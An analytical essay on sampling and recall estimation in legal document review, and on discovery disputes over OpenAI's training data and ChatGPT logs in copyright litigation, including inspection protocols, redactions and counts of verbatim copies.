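Nobody reads the discards, the documents that a review sets aside, so the usual check is to read a random sample of them, which lawyers call an elusion test. Suppose a review of 1,000,000 documents finds 9,000 relevant ones and discards 950,000. Someone then reads a random sample of 2,400 discards and finds 3 relevant ones.

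- The rate of relevant documents in the sample is 3 ÷ 2,400, or 0.125%.
- Applied to all the discards, this gives 950,000 × 0.00125, or about 1,190 missed documents.
- Estimated recall is 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 1,190), or about 88%.

That estimate suggests a good review, but it depends on only three relevant documents found in the sample of discards. A sample could easily contain three even if the true rate would produce an average of only one, or as many as seven. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 250 to 3,470 missed documents, so recall could be between about 72% and 97%. Reading four times as many discards and finding 12 relevant ones would give the same estimate but narrow the interval for recall to about 81% to 94%.

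The usual way of describing such samples can hide this uncertainty. O'Halloran and colleagues give 2,395 as a typical sample size, which has a margin of error of at most about two percentage points. Those are percentage points of the discards, and two percent of 950,000 is 19,000 documents, more than twice as many as the review found. The margin is much smaller when the rate is close to zero, but it still does not directly measure recall.

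Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved two general results about this problem. The first is that nobody can put a useful limit on the number of missed documents by judging only the documents that the search returned. Two collections could have identical search results even if one has no relevant documents among those the search discarded and the other has thousands, so someone has to sample the discarded documents.

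The second result concerns the size of the sample. To show that a search missed fewer than some number of documents, the sample has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of discards divided by that number. For 950,000 discards and 95% confidence, the figures are as follows, assuming that the sample turns up nothing relevant at all:

| To show that the review missed fewer than | Discards to read |
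|---|---|
| 1,000 documents | About 2,800 |
| 100 documents | About 28,000 |
| 10 documents | About 246,000 |

Rare items need large samples. If 100 of 950,000 documents are relevant, a reader will find one in every 9,500 on average.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also require the searcher to fix the search and the rules of the check before looking at the sample. A producing party does not meet this condition if it keeps searching a little more and resampling its discards until it gets a good number.

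### Disagreement about what is relevant

A sample of the discards also leaves out relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. In the example, reviewers read 50,000 documents and rejected 41,000 of them. If 2% of those 41,000 were relevant, the review missed another 820 documents and recall falls from 88% to about 82%, but an elusion test would not detect this.

O'Halloran and colleagues therefore prefer a sample drawn from everything, including documents that reviewers accepted and documents that they rejected. An independent person judges it without knowing the earlier decisions. They compared the two checks on the commercial tool:

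| Subject of the group | Recall, blind sample of everything | Recall, discards judged by the original reviewers | Recall, same discards judged by an independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance reserves | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| Claims handling | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| Audit work | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| Dealings with a related company | 42% | 67% | 93% |
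| Financing and guarantees | 55% | 91% | 40% |

When the original reviewers did the elusion test, it overstated recall by 16 to 36 points in five of the six groups. O'Halloran and colleagues attribute part of this to bias, because the reviewers knew the review was almost over and the sample was not supposed to contain anything relevant. This is plausible, but the independent reviewer's estimates were higher than the original reviewers' in three groups. The bigger flaw may be that the test ignores reviewers' earlier mistakes. In the last row, two people read the same documents and arrived at estimates of 91% and 40%, which is also worrying for anyone who relies on a single number.

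Disagreement like this is normal. The 2011 article describes an earlier study in which two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. Of the documents that at least one team considered relevant, the teams agreed on only 28%. In their 2020 chapter, Grossman and Cormack estimate that a second competent team will accept at most about 70% of the documents a first team considers relevant. Even an excellent review may therefore score only about 70% recall when somebody else judges it. A requesting party that sees a reported recall of 95% should ask who judged the documents.

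Even when people disagree this much, recall can still be used to compare two methods if the same person judges both by the same standard, as at TREC. I find no equally good defense of a single recall figure on its own, so a court that hears only "our recall was 80%" has learned fairly little.

### What courts have asked to see

The producing party normally chooses the tool, judges which training documents are relevant and decides when to stop. It could train the software on a narrow idea of relevance, or stop as soon as embarrassing documents start to appear. In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano conclude that such abuse is possible but that the right review processes can prevent it, and they call for better measures of quality.

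The first important ruling was *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a discrimination case against an advertising company. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of TAR. He wrote that if anyone challenged it, he would want to know what the party had done and why the results were defensible. He might care less about the science inside the vendor's "black box" than about whether it produced "reasonably high recall and high precision". This approach seems too lenient after the Irish study, in which the choice of software made a large difference to recall that the usual test of recall did not show.

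The defendant in *Da Silva Moore* had agreed to disclose its seed set, the documents it first used to train the software. Peck praised this but did not require it, as Bauer (2018) points out. Parties that refuse to disclose theirs can argue that a seed set includes irrelevant documents, which discovery rules do not entitle the other side to see.

Peck returned to the question in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015). He wrote that the contents of the seed set matter much less with continuous active learning, citing Cormack and Grossman's 2014 experiments, and quoted their warning that seeing the seed set gives the requesting party "false comfort". The seed set does seem to matter less, because thousands of later judgments soon outweigh the first few. But the producing party makes those later judgments too, so the requesting party needs some check on the result.

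Courts have increasingly ordered such checks. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, lists orders from 2015 to 2025, starting with a protocol in *Rio Tinto* for testing whether both sides' productions were adequate. In 2024 a California court required the parties in litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers to disclose recall and prevalence (the share of the collection that is relevant), but did not set a minimum for either. In 2023 an Illinois court also asked how important the missed documents were. This is useful because missing one confession matters more than missing 1,190 copies of a newsletter.

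Manual review deserves the same scrutiny. In 2012 Judge Scheindlin, who had decided Zubulake, told the FBI that it would have been wise to test whether its page-by-page review was finding the responsive documents.

### Review by language models

Reviewers can now skip the training documents. Instead, a lawyer writes a prompt that describes what counts as relevant, and a large language model labels each document. Ahmadia and colleagues quote a May 2025 magazine article that said early studies suggested such tools find over 95% of relevant documents. The 2026 studies that describe their methods report somewhat lower rates.

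*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compared the decisions of human reviewers with those of aiR for Review, a commercial tool, on 1,600 documents from a company's earlier legal matter. The tool had 89% recall and 85% precision, but performed less consistently when sorting documents by legal issue. The study used the human decisions as the standard, so these figures measure how closely the tool matched those reviewers and cannot show that it was better than them.

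A larger study by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026 did try to show that, using 45,004 public documents from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Redgrave deliberately made the test hard by counting a document as relevant only if it bore on compliance with the law, not if it merely mentioned opioids or sales. The study compared the same language-model tool with a conventional active-learning tool and a 24-person review team, as Cameron describes in *Gen AI TAR*. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

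| | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) |
| Active learning with human reviewers | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |

These percentages imply that, in the sample, the language model flagged about 224 documents and found 64 of the 73, while the human team flagged about 120 and found 47. The model found more partly because it flagged nearly twice as many documents.

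Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that active learning and the language model are comparable. They argue mainly that human reviewers made the final relevance decisions in one process but not in the other. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no software could have raised the team's recall above about 66%. When Cormack and Grossman applied the reviewers' decisions to both tools, recall was 64% for active learning and 59.5% for the language model.

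They also compared the tools without any human decisions, and active learning reached 97.2% recall against the language model's 88%. This comparison is less convincing because the active-learning tool had sent reviewers 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Counting all of them as "found" would mean a precision of roughly 9%. Cormack and Grossman accept that the cost of using the tool this way would probably be disproportionate. Their own patented variant of active learning was more competitive, roughly matching the language model after training on 2,000 human judgments.

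So the language model probably agreed with this expert more than the review team did, but much of the difference came from the people rather than the older software. Both sides' claims call for some caution, because Cormack and Grossman have a commercial interest in the older methods and Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential. The test also covered only one case, a heavily publicised scandal that may have appeared in the model's training data.

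For a requesting party, confidential prompts are a new version of the seed-set problem. A prompt states the producing party's definition of relevance in plain words, so it would be much more informative than a seed set and quick to read. The Redgrave tool also offered only two practical cut-offs, one strict and one liberal, whereas a ranking lets the parties choose how far down the list to go. These recall figures will soon be out of date because language models improve quickly, but a blind sample works the same way whatever software did the search.

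### Applying the methods to AI records

Ranking should work well on chat logs and other records that people can judge one at a time. The starting example can be fictional, which helps outsiders who have never seen the records. A newspaper could write an imaginary conversation in which a user asks for a paywalled article and the chatbot recites it, then have the software look for similar conversations.

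Some questions about AI records are also easier to judge than a lawyer's idea of relevance. Two reviewers should rarely disagree about whether an AI's answer shares 50 consecutive words with an article, and a computer can check this directly, without any ranking. Deciding whether the answer is a "substitute" for the article requires more judgment, and is more like the questions at TREC.

Sampling the discards carries over too, but it requires very large samples. To show that a search of 20 million conversations missed fewer than 100 relevant ones, someone would have to read about 590,000 discards and find none that were relevant. The parties would probably have to accept a looser guarantee, or use software for a first reading of the sample and check the software's errors separately.

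A producing party should disclose its stopping rule, the tool it used, the recall estimate, the size of the sample behind that estimate, and who judged the sample. It would be better still if the requesting party's own expert judged the sample blind. This would be a very small burden on the producing party and would remove its easiest way of making the result look better than it is.

Technology-assisted review works poorly when relevance depends on a pattern across many records. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot refuses medical questions more often in Spanish than in English. A single refusal can't show this. A ranked search could collect thousands of refusals in both languages, but the regulator would also need to know how many comparable questions the chatbot answered, and continuous active learning is designed to avoid showing those. Random samples of 1,000 medical questions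 in each language would be much more useful, and would usually be enough to detect a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 15%.

Sometimes it helps to have the software rank whole accounts instead of single conversations. A user might ask for the steps of a dangerous procedure in ten separate conversations, each of which looks harmless and ranks low. Grouping the conversations by account may reveal the pattern, but only if de-identification replaces each user's name with a consistent code instead of deleting it.

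## Searching OpenAI's training data in a secured room

Review software needs access to the whole collection, but AI developers are reluctant to let their training data out of their control. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts therefore had to examine the data in an inspection environment, which lawyers often call a sandbox. This is a computer controlled by the party producing the records, on which outsiders may search the records but not take them away.

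### The Tremblay protocol

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California case, authors allege that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on their books without permission. In September 2024 a magistrate judge adopted a protocol, agreed by both sides, for inspecting the training data. *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (Law360, 2024) reports that inspection would take place in a secure room, on a computer isolated from the internet and other networks. The law firm Sterne Kessler describes the protocol as one of the first written specifically for training data and notes that other cases have borrowed from it.

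Lawyers modelled most of these protocols on their protocols for source code (the text of a computer program), which is also valuable and easy to copy. Typically, only people cleared for the strictest level of confidentiality may inspect the data. They may take notes and request printouts, but may not copy the data directly.

These rules suit source code because an expert can open the relevant file, read it and print a few pages. Training data are far too large for that. Sterne Kessler compares the roughly 100 million lines of code in Facebook's app with the 15 trillion tokens on which its owner, Meta, trained the language model Llama 3. Even at ten tokens per line of code, the training data are 15,000 times as large. Visitors depend on the software and processing power in the room to search them. In Tremblay, the plaintiffs' side began searching one of OpenAI's datasets for a single book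 and cancelled the search because it was going to take more than six hours.

The Tremblay protocol provided for a README file, a short guide to what is on the computer, how the data are laid out and how to search them. A guide like this can keep visitors from searching the wrong dataset, but it doesn't make the search faster.

The authors later won more than a visit to the secured room. OpenAI had already produced two datasets, LibGen 1 and LibGen 2, that allegedly contained pirated copies of their books. The authors also wanted "English Colang", which OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that OpenAI offered only the documents longer than 20,000 words. OpenAI argued that producing the whole dataset would be burdensome and would expose the data on a less secure system.

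A cut-off of 20,000 words would catch most complete novels but exclude short stories and excerpts. It would also miss any novel stored by chapter, such as a 90,000-word book divided into 30 chapters of 3,000 words. The authors argued that they could not identify every infringement from the subset, and on 27 January 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset in its original form.

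The judge also let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications secret, and told the two sides to file an updated security protocol under seal. This seems a fair exchange. If the authors' experts could work on their own system, as OpenAI's objection implies, they could choose their own software and run searches overnight. But because the protocol is secret, other plaintiffs cannot copy whatever worked.

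### The newspapers' inspection

In February 2024 The New York Times asked OpenAI for documents showing how much Times content was in the training datasets, and for a list of every item in them. OpenAI offered an inspection instead, and the two sides negotiated for five months, according to the News Plaintiffs. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said that it did "not currently have tools" to search the datasets efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. It offered to provide laptops in a single room in San Francisco, a city where neither The Times's law firm nor the Daily News's had an office. The judge questioned why it would be more efficient for the plaintiffs to do the searching, but ordered the arrangement.

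A *Training Data Inspection Protocol* dated 4 October 2024, apparently from this case, describes a secured laptop connected to a host computer that held the data. OpenAI would provide the data "as maintained by OpenAI in the ordinary course of business". This wording is nearly the same as that of the older rule on document dumps and has the same weakness for an outsider.

The inspection began badly. In a letter to the court on 2 November, the newspapers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week alone. They said that OpenAI had shut down searches they had started and had refused to install some software packages that they had supplied in advance. On 20 November they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased all of their programs and search results from one of the virtual machines set aside for them. (A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but runs on shared hardware.)

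OpenAI denies that it destroyed anything. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that The Times asked for a change to the machine's setup that wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which The Times was wrongly using to store its searches. It also says that no actual data were lost and that The Times only needed to rerun the searches.

Public documents don't establish who was responsible, but OpenAI's account makes the loss sound smaller than it may have been. Folder names can be the only record of which search, on which dataset, produced a given file of results. Running the searches again also takes time, as the plaintiffs in Tremblay found with just one book.

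### Who should run the search

In their letter of 20 November, the newspapers also argued that OpenAI was "in the best position to search its own datasets" with its own tools and equipment. They then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

The plaintiffs had also tried a more direct approach, the request for admission, which is a written statement that the other side must admit or deny. Authors in a related class action asked OpenAI to admit or deny that each of their works was in its training dataset and had been used to train its models. The newspapers served requests for admission too. A request about a specific work is a membership query with legal force, and few answers would be more useful to a rights holder.

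OpenAI would have to search for each work before answering requests about it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers are now asserting 10.8 million works. One request for each work in each of ten datasets would total 108 million. A single table would be more practical, with a row for every article found and columns for the dataset, the web address and the length of the longest matching passage.

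Searching for millions of articles need not take millions of times as long as searching for one. Software can do it in a single pass through the data:

1. It divides every article into overlapping sequences of, say, six words. An article of 800 words has 795 of them.
2. It converts each sequence into a hash and stores these short codes in a lookup table.
3. It reads the training data once, computes the code for every six-word sequence it meets, and checks whether the code is in the table.
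4. It records each match, along with the document that contained it.

If the 10.8 million works averaged 800 words, the table would hold about 8.6 billion codes. At eight bytes each, the codes would take up at least 69 gigabytes. A table that size fits in the memory of a large server but not an ordinary laptop, which supports the newspapers' argument that OpenAI should run the main search.

But the newspapers would then have to trust the result. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) points out, about the chat logs in the same litigation, that a party can argue it has no way to validate the search results if it does not control the search tool, the index and the matching rules.

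The secured room could help with this. Suppose the newspapers' experts spend a few days there and find 100 passages from their articles by whatever methods they like, without telling OpenAI which ones. If OpenAI's search later returns 95 of them, the search is probably working. If it returns 40, something is wrong with the matching rule, or OpenAI has left out some of the data. The estimate would be too favourable if the experts found mostly passages that are easy to match, so they should look for altered and partial copies too. A few days of searching would test a result covering millions of articles.

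### What six-word matching finds

The matching rule determines what counts as a copy. Take this invented sentence from a newspaper: "The mayor quietly sold the old ferry terminal to her brother's firm last winter." It has 14 words and therefore nine six-word sequences, beginning with "the mayor quietly sold the old" and ending with "to her brother's firm last winter". A search for those nine sequences would give these results:

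| Text in the training data | Sequences matched |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence, copied exactly | 9 |
| A quotation of eight words: "sold the old ferry terminal to her brother's" | 3 |
| A quotation of five words: "sold the old ferry terminal" | 0 |
| The whole sentence, with "boat" instead of "ferry" | 3 |
| The whole sentence, with "disused" instead of "old" and "company" instead of "firm" | 0 |
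| A paraphrase: "Last winter a company owned by the mayor's brother bought the ferry terminal without any announcement." | 0 |

In the fifth row, 12 of the 14 words are unchanged, but the search finds nothing because no six consecutive words match. Light editing is less of a problem for a whole article. If someone changed ten separate words in an 800-word article, each change would break at most six of the 795 six-word sequences, and at least 735 would still match.

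Differences a reader would barely notice can also change the search results. If the newspaper's archive has a curly apostrophe in "brother's" and the training data have a straight one, a strict search would find five sequences instead of nine. The two sides should agree to standardise punctuation and capital letters before the search starts.

Missing a paraphrase may be acceptable in a copyright case, since copyright protects an article's wording, not its facts. But it would be a serious failure for an auditor checking whether a model's training data included the questions in a safety test, because a reworded question can still reveal the answer.

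Matching only six words can also produce false matches. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), an Associated Press report on this dispute, contains the words "respond to a request for comment", as do many other news articles. A search that counted any single match as a copy would have very low precision. Requiring 20 matches in the same document would remove most of these false matches, but it would also remove short quotations. The best threshold depends on whether the visitor is looking for complete articles or for any use at all.

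Searching by web address avoids some of these difficulties, because it can find an article from a newspaper's site however much the developer's cleaning has altered the text. But it will miss copies on other sites and any record whose address the developer has removed. Running both searches should therefore find more than running either alone, though both would miss a paraphrase on another site.

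### The Project Giraffe allegations

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. One of their main allegations is that OpenAI could search its training data all along and had already searched it for their articles.

Much of the evidence is secret. The filing relies on testimony from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, but the public version of his deposition is largely redacted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The following description of the searches comes from the plaintiffs.

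According to the News Plaintiffs, the work began in May 2022, before ChatGPT was available, and led to a filter that could stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. As part of this work, known as Project Giraffe, OpenAI built tools that searched its training datasets for the plaintiffs' content. It then "pruned" the resulting datasets, keeping text from The Times that a model was likely to reproduce and removing text below a certain threshold. The filing gives this sequence of events:

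| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The word "Giraffe" appears in a list of search terms attached to an email |
| September 2024 | OpenAI tells the court that it has no tools to search the training datasets efficiently |
| February 2025 | The newspapers identify Giraffe datasets in OpenAI's documents and code; OpenAI responds that the tool does not do what they are asking for |
| March 2025 | OpenAI writes that it has no existing tool that can search for the newspapers' "intellectual property" |
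| June 2025 | OpenAI produces some of the datasets |
| April 2026 | Monaco testifies about them in a second deposition |

The second deposition took place because Judge Ona Wang found that Monaco had been badly underprepared for the first. According to a news report reposted by the copyright blogger Currier, Wang ordered another three and a half hours of questioning and put off deciding on sanctions until she saw how it went.

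OpenAI opposed the July sanctions motion in August. It accused the news organisations of trying to "rewrite history" and find an "end run around proving their case", according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026). It also said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions in American litigation. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine and accuses the plaintiffs of mischaracterising events.

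The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by late November 2026. OpenAI's page about the lawsuit lists orders in its favour from August and October, but none on sanctions.

OpenAI's earlier statements suggest what the disagreement is about. Its lawyer told the court that the Giraffe evaluations were meant to answer "a different question", although one "closely related" to what the plaintiffs wanted to know. This may well be true, because a tool for finding text that a model may recite can't necessarily list every article in the training data. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 Times articles and a model is likely to reproduce 50 of them. A pruned dataset might contain only those 50. It would be strong evidence about copying in the model's answers, but anyone who used it to count the Times articles in the full dataset would be wrong by a factor of 20.

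OpenAI has a weaker case for not mentioning the tool. In September 2024 the judge had to decide who should search the data and how. Even an incomplete earlier search would have been relevant to that decision, and it could have shown the newspapers which datasets to check first. If the plaintiffs' description is accurate, OpenAI's statement that it had no efficient tools may have been literally defensible but still given the judge the wrong impression. The newspapers could not easily challenge that statement without OpenAI's own records, a problem Cen and colleagues call the privatization of proof.

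Some of the searches may be privileged. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI's list of privileged documents includes one item related to the project, described as prepared at the direction of its outside lawyers. The court denied their request to make OpenAI produce or list the evaluations it carried out after the lawsuit began, but left them free to ask again. OpenAI would find it harder to withhold searches from 2022, before the lawsuit.

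### A better-equipped room

OpenAI could have made the inspection go much better without giving the newspapers a copy of the data, most easily by describing the datasets properly. A visitor can learn almost nothing from a name like "English Colang". In May 2026 the newspapers asked OpenAI about a dataset of 78 million ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI had opposed producing for months. OpenAI replied that it had been available on the training-data machine since April 2025. The newspapers suspect that OpenAI either had hidden it there or did not know it was there, and a directory of the datasets would have prevented both.

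Other developers have agreed to provide a directory of their training data. In a case brought by authors against Anthropic, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) requires a file that lists the training data and briefly describes its layout and format. A more useful directory would also give each dataset's size, explain its fields, and list the models the developer trained on it. An engineer could probably write this for a few hundred datasets in a week or two.

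An index would cost more, but it would let visitors ask follow-up questions without rereading all the data each time. (A later section explains how such indexes work.) Sterne Kessler suggests a cheaper substitute, in which the developer computes a hash for every work in the dataset and the plaintiff compares them with hashes of its own works. This is appealing because neither side has to show the other its text. But changing a single character changes the hash of the whole work, so removing a page number or a copyright notice from a book would prevent a match. Hashes of short sequences would be much more reliable.

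Storage matters more in a secured room because visitors can't take their results home, so the copy in the room may be the only one. OpenAI should have provided a backed-up drive, labelled any temporary drives clearly, and saved the visitors' work before changing a machine, whoever had asked for the change. It could also have let them leave with a list of matches showing document numbers and counts but no training text. Such a list would be of little use to a competitor, and it would have made the November loss much easier for the newspapers to recover from.

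Whether visitors should be allowed to run their own software is a harder question. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be careful about running unfamiliar programs on a machine connected to its training data, which also include other people's copyrighted work. But visitors who can use only the producing party's tools can run only the analyses those tools support. The parties could agree on a list of programs and test them on harmless data before the visit. In a lawsuit by record companies against the music generator Udio, the plaintiffs were able to use Audible Magic, an established program for identifying recordings, on the training data. An independent program that both sides already trust is a good solution where one exists.

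Finally, the producing party should list the relevant searches it has already run. Each entry would give the date and purpose, the datasets, the text searched for, the matching rule and the location of the results. If the company considers a search privileged, it can say so and let the judge decide. OpenAI could have handed over such a list at the hearing in September 2024, before anyone travelled to San Francisco to search the data.

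## The production of 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The training data could show what OpenAI had copied, but the news organisations also wanted the chat logs to find out how often ChatGPT had repeated their articles to users. The two sides spent most of 2025 arguing about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over, who should search them and how much text OpenAI could remove first. OpenAI now relies on the resulting sample to argue that ChatGPT almost never reproduces a news article, so any flaws in the sample could affect the outcome of the case.

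### The size of the sample

According to OpenAI, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. By July the news organisations were asking for 120 million, from December 2022 (just after ChatGPT's launch) to November 2024, to see how common copying was and how it had changed over those two years. OpenAI offered 20 million, arguing that every additional record would require more computing and engineering. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also warned that the logs, which often run to more than 5,000 words, may include addresses or passwords.

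The news organisations' expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would contain relevant material, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. The organisations accepted the smaller sample as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

### OpenAI's offer to hand over only the hits

In autumn 2025 OpenAI decided not to hand over the whole sample after all. It offered instead to search the 20 million conversations itself, using n-gram matching and other methods, and to give the news organisations only the ones that looked relevant.

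OpenAI's main reason for opposing the production was privacy. In a letter to Judge Wang on 14 November, OpenAI (2025) said that its de-identification process would remove details that directly identify a user but leave other private information, such as medical histories, trading strategies and confidential source code. It argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. It also pointed out that The Times had objected to producing 82,150 logs of its own use of OpenAI's models, citing the same kinds of sensitive information.

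These are serious objections. If a user tells ChatGPT about a rare illness and mentions being the only vet on a small island, masking their name will not hide who they are. The users also had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and most probably did not know that lawyers might read their conversations.

Wang had already ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce all 20 million conversations, and she refused to reconsider on 2 December, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. She thought conversations without the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. One factor in fair use is whether the copying harms the market for the original, so it matters what people mostly use ChatGPT for. She also counted the reduction from tens of billions of conversations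 to 20 million as a privacy safeguard, along with de-identification and the protective order, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

Wang was suspicious of OpenAI's change of course. She wrote that if OpenAI had never intended to produce the whole sample, it should not have spent time and money de-identifying all of it.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case, but Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker because they had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* describes the search proposal that Wang had rejected.

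OpenAI's offer also had a practical problem, because an n-gram search misses close paraphrases. The news organisations could not have measured what share of the relevant conversations the search found without access to the ones it discarded. They would have had to accept OpenAI's word for how rare copying is, and that rarity became one of OpenAI's main arguments.

A compromise could have protected users better. The news organisations' experts could have run their own searches of the full text on a computer that OpenAI controlled, and taken away only the hits. OpenAI eventually provided the sample under access controls meant to stop The Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. Those controls gave OpenAI less reason to remove so much of the text.

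### How 19 billion redactions made the logs unusable

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. That would be roughly one for every five words in a 5,000-word conversation. At a hearing on 15 January, Judge Wang used a figure of 15.4 million logs and calculated more than a thousand redactions per log.

OpenAI told her that it had used an AI redaction tool, which it had "augmented". Wang replied that the additional layers of redaction had made the data "unusable", and that this was no excuse after months of fighting over the logs. (These were remarks at a hearing, which the News Plaintiffs quote in their sanctions motion. They were not a ruling that OpenAI had acted in bad faith.)

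OpenAI had warned in its November letter that it would strengthen its de-identification if it had to hand over the whole sample, and it later called the redactions "intentionally robust". But a newspaper's name is not private information about a user, and masking it makes the logs much harder to search while doing little to protect anyone.

An invented example shows how much redaction can take away from a search. A user asks ChatGPT for Maria Delgado's article in the *Harbour Courier* and includes its web address. The answer contains this sentence from the article: "Mayor Ruth Hale quietly sold the Eastport ferry terminal to her brother's firm, Hale Marine, last March." A redaction tool then masks the web address and every name of a person, place, organisation or month.

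| Search | Original conversation | Masked conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's name | Found | Not found |
| The reporter's name | Found | Not found |
| The article's web address | Found | Not found |
| Six-word sequences from the sentence | 12 matches | 1 match |
| The word "ferry" | Found, along with every other conversation about ferries | The same |

The only six-word sequence left is "ferry terminal to her brother's firm". If the tool also masked "brother's" as a family detail, none would remain. News articles are particularly vulnerable to this because they contain so many names, dates and places. If a tool masked every fifth word of an answer, no run of unmasked words would be longer than four, and a search for six-word matches would find nothing even if the answer were a perfect copy.

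Searching for the mask itself would not help. If the tool replaces every organisation's name with the same label, a search for that label can't distinguish the newspaper from a user's bank.

OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January 2026. The news organisations say it still masked many of their names and web domains, which hampered their searches. Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* describes their complaint that OpenAI had also replaced the conversations' identifiers with hashes. Unless OpenAI supplied a list linking the old identifiers to the hashes, the news organisations could not easily check that they had received the conversations they selected.

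OpenAI could have avoided much of this by giving its tool a list of names to leave unchanged. The 19 news outlets in the case would have been easy to include. Reporters' names are harder, because some users will share a name with a reporter.

Searching before masking would have been better still. OpenAI could have run agreed searches on the original text and stored the results in new columns. For example, one column could have listed the outlets each conversation names, and another could have given the length of its longest match with any of the publishers' articles. The news organisations could then have sorted the 20 million conversations by those columns, even if the text remained heavily masked.

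### Another 88 million conversations

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, in one set of 78 million and another of 10 million. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described them as "recently discovered". But the News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI had assembled and de-identified the larger set by June 2023.

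These older conversations are useful because they can show what ChatGPT wrote before OpenAI added the filter. In its brief in the book authors' case, OpenAI (2026) explained that the filter checks ChatGPT's output, as the model generates it, against an index of passages from the training data. OpenAI chose these passages by running internal tests to find the ones its models were most likely to repeat. The index is a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored passage but occasionally reports a match that isn't there.

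OpenAI objected that the two sets came from the same pool of conversations as the 20 million, and were incomplete and unrepresentative. The sets probably are unrepresentative. They cannot show how often ChatGPT copied text after the filter arrived, and the news organisations acknowledge that they contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to help it answer. But they could be very useful for comparing copying before and after the filter.

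The news organisations also complain that OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified conversations while it was over-redacting the 20 million. OpenAI had told the court that giving data to people outside the company requires a separate de-identification process. Being more careful with outsiders is reasonable, but it does not explain why OpenAI removed the names of newspapers.

### The 24 verbatim copies

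In September 2026 both sides asked Judge Stein to decide central questions in the case without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that its expert had searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 verbatim copies. OpenAI repeated the figure in a brief on 23 October, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports. The September brief also gives the rates that the publishers' own experts found:

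| Expert for | Reported rate | Copies per million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1.2 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.02 |

The lower rates probably reflect smaller collections of articles, but the experts do not all seem to have divided by the same number. The Intercept's rate would mean 0.4 of a copy in 20 million conversations, which is impossible. Its expert may have divided by the number of individual answers, about 95 million in the sample, or included the other 88 million conversations. The rate for The Times and the Daily News group works out to 22 copies in 20 million conversations, close to OpenAI's 24.

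In its description of the search, OpenAI does not say how many matching words made a copy "verbatim". The longest copies the experts identified were 29 and 43 words, so a minimum of 50 words would have reduced the count to zero. A minimum of six would probably have added many stock phrases. In the authors' case, OpenAI used a looser definition and counted "verbatim or near-verbatim" copies of 212 books. It found 14 in the same sample, of which 12 were no longer than 32 words and the others were 67 and 122 words. A count of copies is hard to interpret without the matching rule, so OpenAI should have put the rule next to the number.

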